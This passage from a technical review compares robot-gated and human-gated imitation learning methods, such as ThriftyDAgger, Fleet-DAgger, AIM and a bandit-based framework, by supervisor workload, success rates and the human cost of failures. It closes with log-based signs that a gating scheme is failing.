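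|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

On NASA-TLX scales, people reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger. This is some of the best evidence that robot-gating can reduce workload, especially because people using the robot-gated methods were also playing a demanding game. But watching one robot may be much easier than watching three, so the result doesn't show that robot-gating would help someone supervising a single robot.

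Robot-gating works well only if the robot chooses the right times to request help. SafeDAgger's supervisors didn't have to watch, but they dealt with twice as many interruptions and the robots placed fewer rings than under constant watching.

### Fleet-DAgger and many supervisors

When many robots share a few supervisors, the software also has to decide which robot gets help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed judging such decisions by return on human effort:

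return = average of (M/N) · Σ r(t) / (1 + Σ h(t)),

where M is the number of supervisors, N is the number of robots, r(t) is the reward that all the robots earn at time t and h(t) is the number of supervisors who are helping a robot at that time. The sums run over the whole period of operation. The 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps.

Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 4,000 tasks, earning one unit of reward for each, and the supervisors spend 20,000 time steps helping. If time is measured in hundreds of steps, as in the experiments, the return is 0.1 × 4,000/201, or about 2.0.

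Their best method first helps robots that are stuck and need a person to reset them, then robots that are uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training it ignores stuck robots, because they would soon fail again and learn nothing from being reset, while demonstrating the task to another robot improves the policy they all share. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, it completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three environments, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high.

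The measure counts only the time supervisors spend helping, but an employer would also pay for the time they spend waiting. If the ten supervisors in the example were on duty for 10,000 steps each, counting all of their time would reduce the return from 2.0 to 0.4. The model also assumes that supervisors switch between robots instantly and understand each scene perfectly, so it leaves out the effort of switching, which LazyDAgger had included. A failure reduces the return only through lost tasks and reset time, so a serious crash would count much like a fallen block.

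In the simulations, the supervisors were programs. In a test with four real robot arms and two human supervisors, the method still performed best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a less useful signal with human supervisors, because people switch between equally good actions, which leads the robot to request help it doesn't need.

### AIM and requests that fade as the learner improves

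Two methods from 2025 try to improve on these signals. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents AIM, which trains software to predict when a supervisor would have stepped in. A supervisor watches the first one or two drives and takes over when necessary. The software then learns a score for each pair of state and action. The target is −1 for the supervisor's own action, and +1 for the learner's action if it differs from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. A high score triggers a request for help.

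As the learner's actions approach the supervisor's, fewer of them have a target of +1, so scores fall and requests become rarer. Training also passes scores back to earlier states, so a request can come before the mistake. In one driving simulator example, AIM requested help when a car ahead turned suddenly, but a method based on uncertainty did not. The uncertainty-based method later requested help on a curve that its learner could already handle.

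On a test road with cones and a roadblock, AIM requested help only near those obstacles after 2,000 training steps, and not at all after 4,000. ThriftyDAgger was still requesting help near them.

In heavier simulated traffic, with 2,000 steps of expert involvement, learners trained with AIM completed 82 percent of test drives, compared with 61 percent for HG-DAgger's learners, 58 percent for ThriftyDAgger's and 84 percent for the expert itself. The comparison with HG-DAgger assumes that watching takes as much effort as driving, because the researchers counted every step equally. HG-DAgger's expert drove for about 900 steps and watched for 1,100, while AIM's drove for about 1,900. Evidence from partly automated cars makes this assumption defensible for mental work. But if watching took half as much effort as driving, HG-DAgger could have trained for about 30 percent longer with the same total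 effort, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

The expert in every test was a trained program, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no trials with people. AIM's lower demands on a human supervisor are therefore inferred from the number of steps. It is also unclear how well AIM would learn from a person who steps in late or inconsistently.

### Predictive Preference Learning and a view of the next second

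A different approach keeps the supervisor watching but makes the watching more productive. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a human-gated method in which dots on the screen show where the car will be over the next second if it continues its current action. The dots are green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a collision. The supervisor therefore no longer has to guess the car's next move from its speed and steering.

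The method also gets more information from each takeover. If the supervisor steers left when the learner would have gone straight, the software assumes that steering left would also have been better at the next four predicted positions, so each step of human control provides five comparisons. Looking too few steps ahead leaves out the dangerous positions the learner is heading for, while looking too far ahead adds wrong comparisons, because the steering that suits the car's current position may not be what the supervisor would choose further along the predicted path. Four steps worked best in the driving task.

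Five students with driving licences and experience of video games trained cars in the simulator. They practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Each method then had 10,000 steps of training:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate in test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
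| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |

Proxy Value Propagation, an earlier human-gated method, learns high values for the supervisor's actions and low values for the actions the supervisor overrode. Expert Intervention Learning did well on a model car but failed almost completely at driving in heavy traffic. Its failure may be specific to that setting, since it reached 53 percent in a simulated table-wiping task with a program as the expert.

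Training a car with Predictive Preference Learning took 12 minutes, but the students watched throughout. Cai and colleagues say the display significantly reduces the mental burden of anticipating what the car will do, but they didn't measure workload. The display might make watching easier, or it might add something else to watch. In the hour calculation, the method reduces the effort of takeovers and perhaps the effort of each minute of watching, but the supervisor still watches for all 60 minutes.

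### Measured and inferred workload

A scheme that needs fewer human inputs doesn't necessarily feel easier to supervise. With Easy-IIL, for example, workload fell much less than the number of human actions did. Claims about gating methods therefore need sorting by what the researchers measured:

| Method | Supervisor | Basis for the claim about effort |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | A program | Inferred from the number of queries |
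| LazyDAgger | Programs, and a person in the cloth task | Inferred from switches and actions |
| ThriftyDAgger | Ten people in the three-robot study | Measured by questionnaire |
| Fleet-DAgger | Programs, and two people with real arms | Inferred from time spent helping |
| AIM | A program | Inferred from steps of involvement |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Programs and five people | Inferred from steps under human control |

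In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a real robot as it explored. The robot had learned to send an alert when help was likely to be useful, instead of following a fixed rule such as sending one whenever its speed crossed a threshold. With the learned alerts, people reported significantly lower workload and the robot explored better. Average NASA-TLX workload scores ranged from 39 to 52 across conditions. The sample was small and made up mostly of novices, who may be more distracted by false alerts than experienced operators, or less willing to ignore them.

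Both studies that measured workload found that well-chosen requests reduced it. Neither lasted nearly as long as a working shift, so it is still unclear how people cope with hours of interruptions.

### Putting a price on failure

None of the gating methods so far assigns an amount of human time to a failure, although the hour calculation depends on it. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, does. Before each attempt at a task, its software chooses whether a person, the learner or, in some tests, a second program will control the robot. A demonstration counts as one unit of human time, and a failure counts as more because somebody has to recover the robot.

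The choice is an example of a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with several machines has to balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying the others to learn more about them. Here the software estimates each controller's chance of success from earlier attempts that began in similar positions. For the learner, it uses only the most recent 50 attempts, since older results describe a policy that has since changed. The estimated cost of letting the learner try is

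(1 − p − α·σ) · F,

where p is the estimated chance of success, σ is the uncertainty in that estimate, F is the cost of a failure and α controls how willing the software is to experiment. If the result is greater than 1, a demonstration costs less, and the software requests one.

Suppose a failure takes as much human effort as five demonstrations, p is 0.70, σ is 0.15 and α is 1. The estimated effort of letting the learner try is 0.75 demonstrations, less than the effort of giving one, so the learner tries. After more attempts, p is still 0.70 but σ has fallen to 0.05. The estimate is now 1.25, so the software requests a demonstration. The software therefore lets the learner try at first, then stops if it doesn't succeed often enough.

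The learner needs a higher chance of success to act without help when failures count for more. Once the uncertainty is small, it needs a 67 percent chance if a failure counts as much as three demonstrations, 80 percent if it counts as much as five and 86 percent if it counts as much as seven.

Rigter and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that pushed blocks along a table, using demonstrations that people had recorded beforehand. They compared the bandit with a fixed schedule that began with 300 or 400 demonstrations and then left everything to the learner. The table gives averages over 15 runs of 1,200 attempts each, with the number of failures calculated from the costs:

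| Cost of a failure | Bandit: demonstrations | Bandit: failures | Bandit: total cost | Schedule: demonstrations | Schedule: failures | Schedule: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 281 | 116 | 629 | 300 | 138 | 715 |
| 5 | 332 | 98 | 820 | 300 | 132 | 959 |
| 7 | 421 | 92 | 1,067 | 400 | 108 | 1,154 |

The bandit's total penalty was 12, 14 and 8 percent lower. Results varied a lot between runs, and the 8 percent difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. As the penalty for failure increased, the bandit requested more demonstrations and failed less often, as it should.

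When demonstrations were capped at 120, the fixed schedule was ahead at first because it received them all immediately. The bandit still reached a high success rate sooner, because its demonstrations came from starting positions where the learner was still failing. On a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door, both methods used 142 demonstrations over 400 attempts. The total cost was 442 for the bandit and 517 for the schedule, which means the bandit failed about 60 times and the schedule about 75. Each method was run only once.

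In one simulated navigation task, the fixed schedule had a slightly lower cost than the best version of the bandit, 349 compared with 358. Demonstrations alone were enough to learn this simple task, so trying the learner early only added failures. But the schedule did better only with 130 demonstrations. Its cost was 409 with 100 demonstrations and 517 with 70. A designer rarely knows the right number beforehand, which is a good reason to use the bandit even when a perfect schedule would be slightly better.

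This approach suits failures that waste time more than failures that injure people. The software treats uncertainty as a reason to let the learner try, which is sensible with blocks on a table but reckless with a car near pedestrians. For dangerous tasks, a designer should reverse the sign of α so that uncertainty counts against the learner. More serious failures also require more evidence that the learner is reliable. If a failure counts as much as 1,000 demonstrations, the learner needs a success rate above 99.9 percent, and establishing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 successes in a row.

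The costs also leave out the effort of watching for failures. The software decides whether to request help once, before each attempt, and relies on somebody finding out if the attempt fails. A block that falls off a table is easy to detect automatically, but a badly packed parcel may need a person to check it.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

A robot-gated scheme that worked in a pilot can get worse as the learner, the tasks or the supervisors change. Most of the signs show up in a log that records, for each request, when it arrived, when the supervisor responded, how long the help took and whether the learner needed it. The supervisor can record whether the help was needed with one button. Planning the log early is worthwhile, because the logs from *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* didn't allow a reliable comparison of alerts by type of failure.

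**Clustered requests.** If requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, the variance of the number per minute is about equal to its average. A variance several times larger suggests a common cause. Requests from many robots at once may come from one event, such as the power cut that affected driverless taxis in San Francisco, and one answer might resolve them all. Repeated requests from the same robot within a minute suggest that the software returns control to the robot too early, as SafeDAgger did with the cloth. A stricter threshold for returning control should help.

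People who have dealt with many false requests may stop responding. Ignoring a request saves no effort if the learner needed help, because nobody prevents the failure that the software detected. In the hour calculation, a supervisor who ignored a third of all requests would leave, on average, one more case of trouble without help. The designer should look at the false requests first, because telling people to respond faster doesn't address the cause.

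A longer delay before a supervisor starts to respond suggests that too many requests are arriving or that the supervisor is absorbed in other work. A longer time to answer once they have started suggests fatigue or harder problems. Harder problems can be a sign that the learner is improving, because a learner that has mastered the easy cases requests help only with the rest. If the same supervisor is also slower on familiar problems late in a shift, fatigue is the more likely explanation.

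The share of false requests can rise simply because the learner has improved. This is almost inevitable with a fixed budget, because software that requests help in the riskiest 1 percent of situations will keep doing so even when the learner can handle nearly all of them. The number of false requests per hour is a better guide than the share because it determines how much effort they take. If the learner now needs help half as often, the designer can try reducing the budget, as long as missed failures don't increase.

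**Failures without a request** are the most serious sign and the only one that a log of requests can't reveal. A day without requests may mean that the learner coped well or that it failed without noticing, so somebody has to check a random sample of the work it did without requesting help. If 1 percent of that work contains a failure, checking 100 pieces gives a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance. These checks should be counted in the human effort that robot-gating requires. If the failures share a feature, such as a type of junction or parcel, a supervisor should go back to watching the learner in those situations until it has learned to recognise them.
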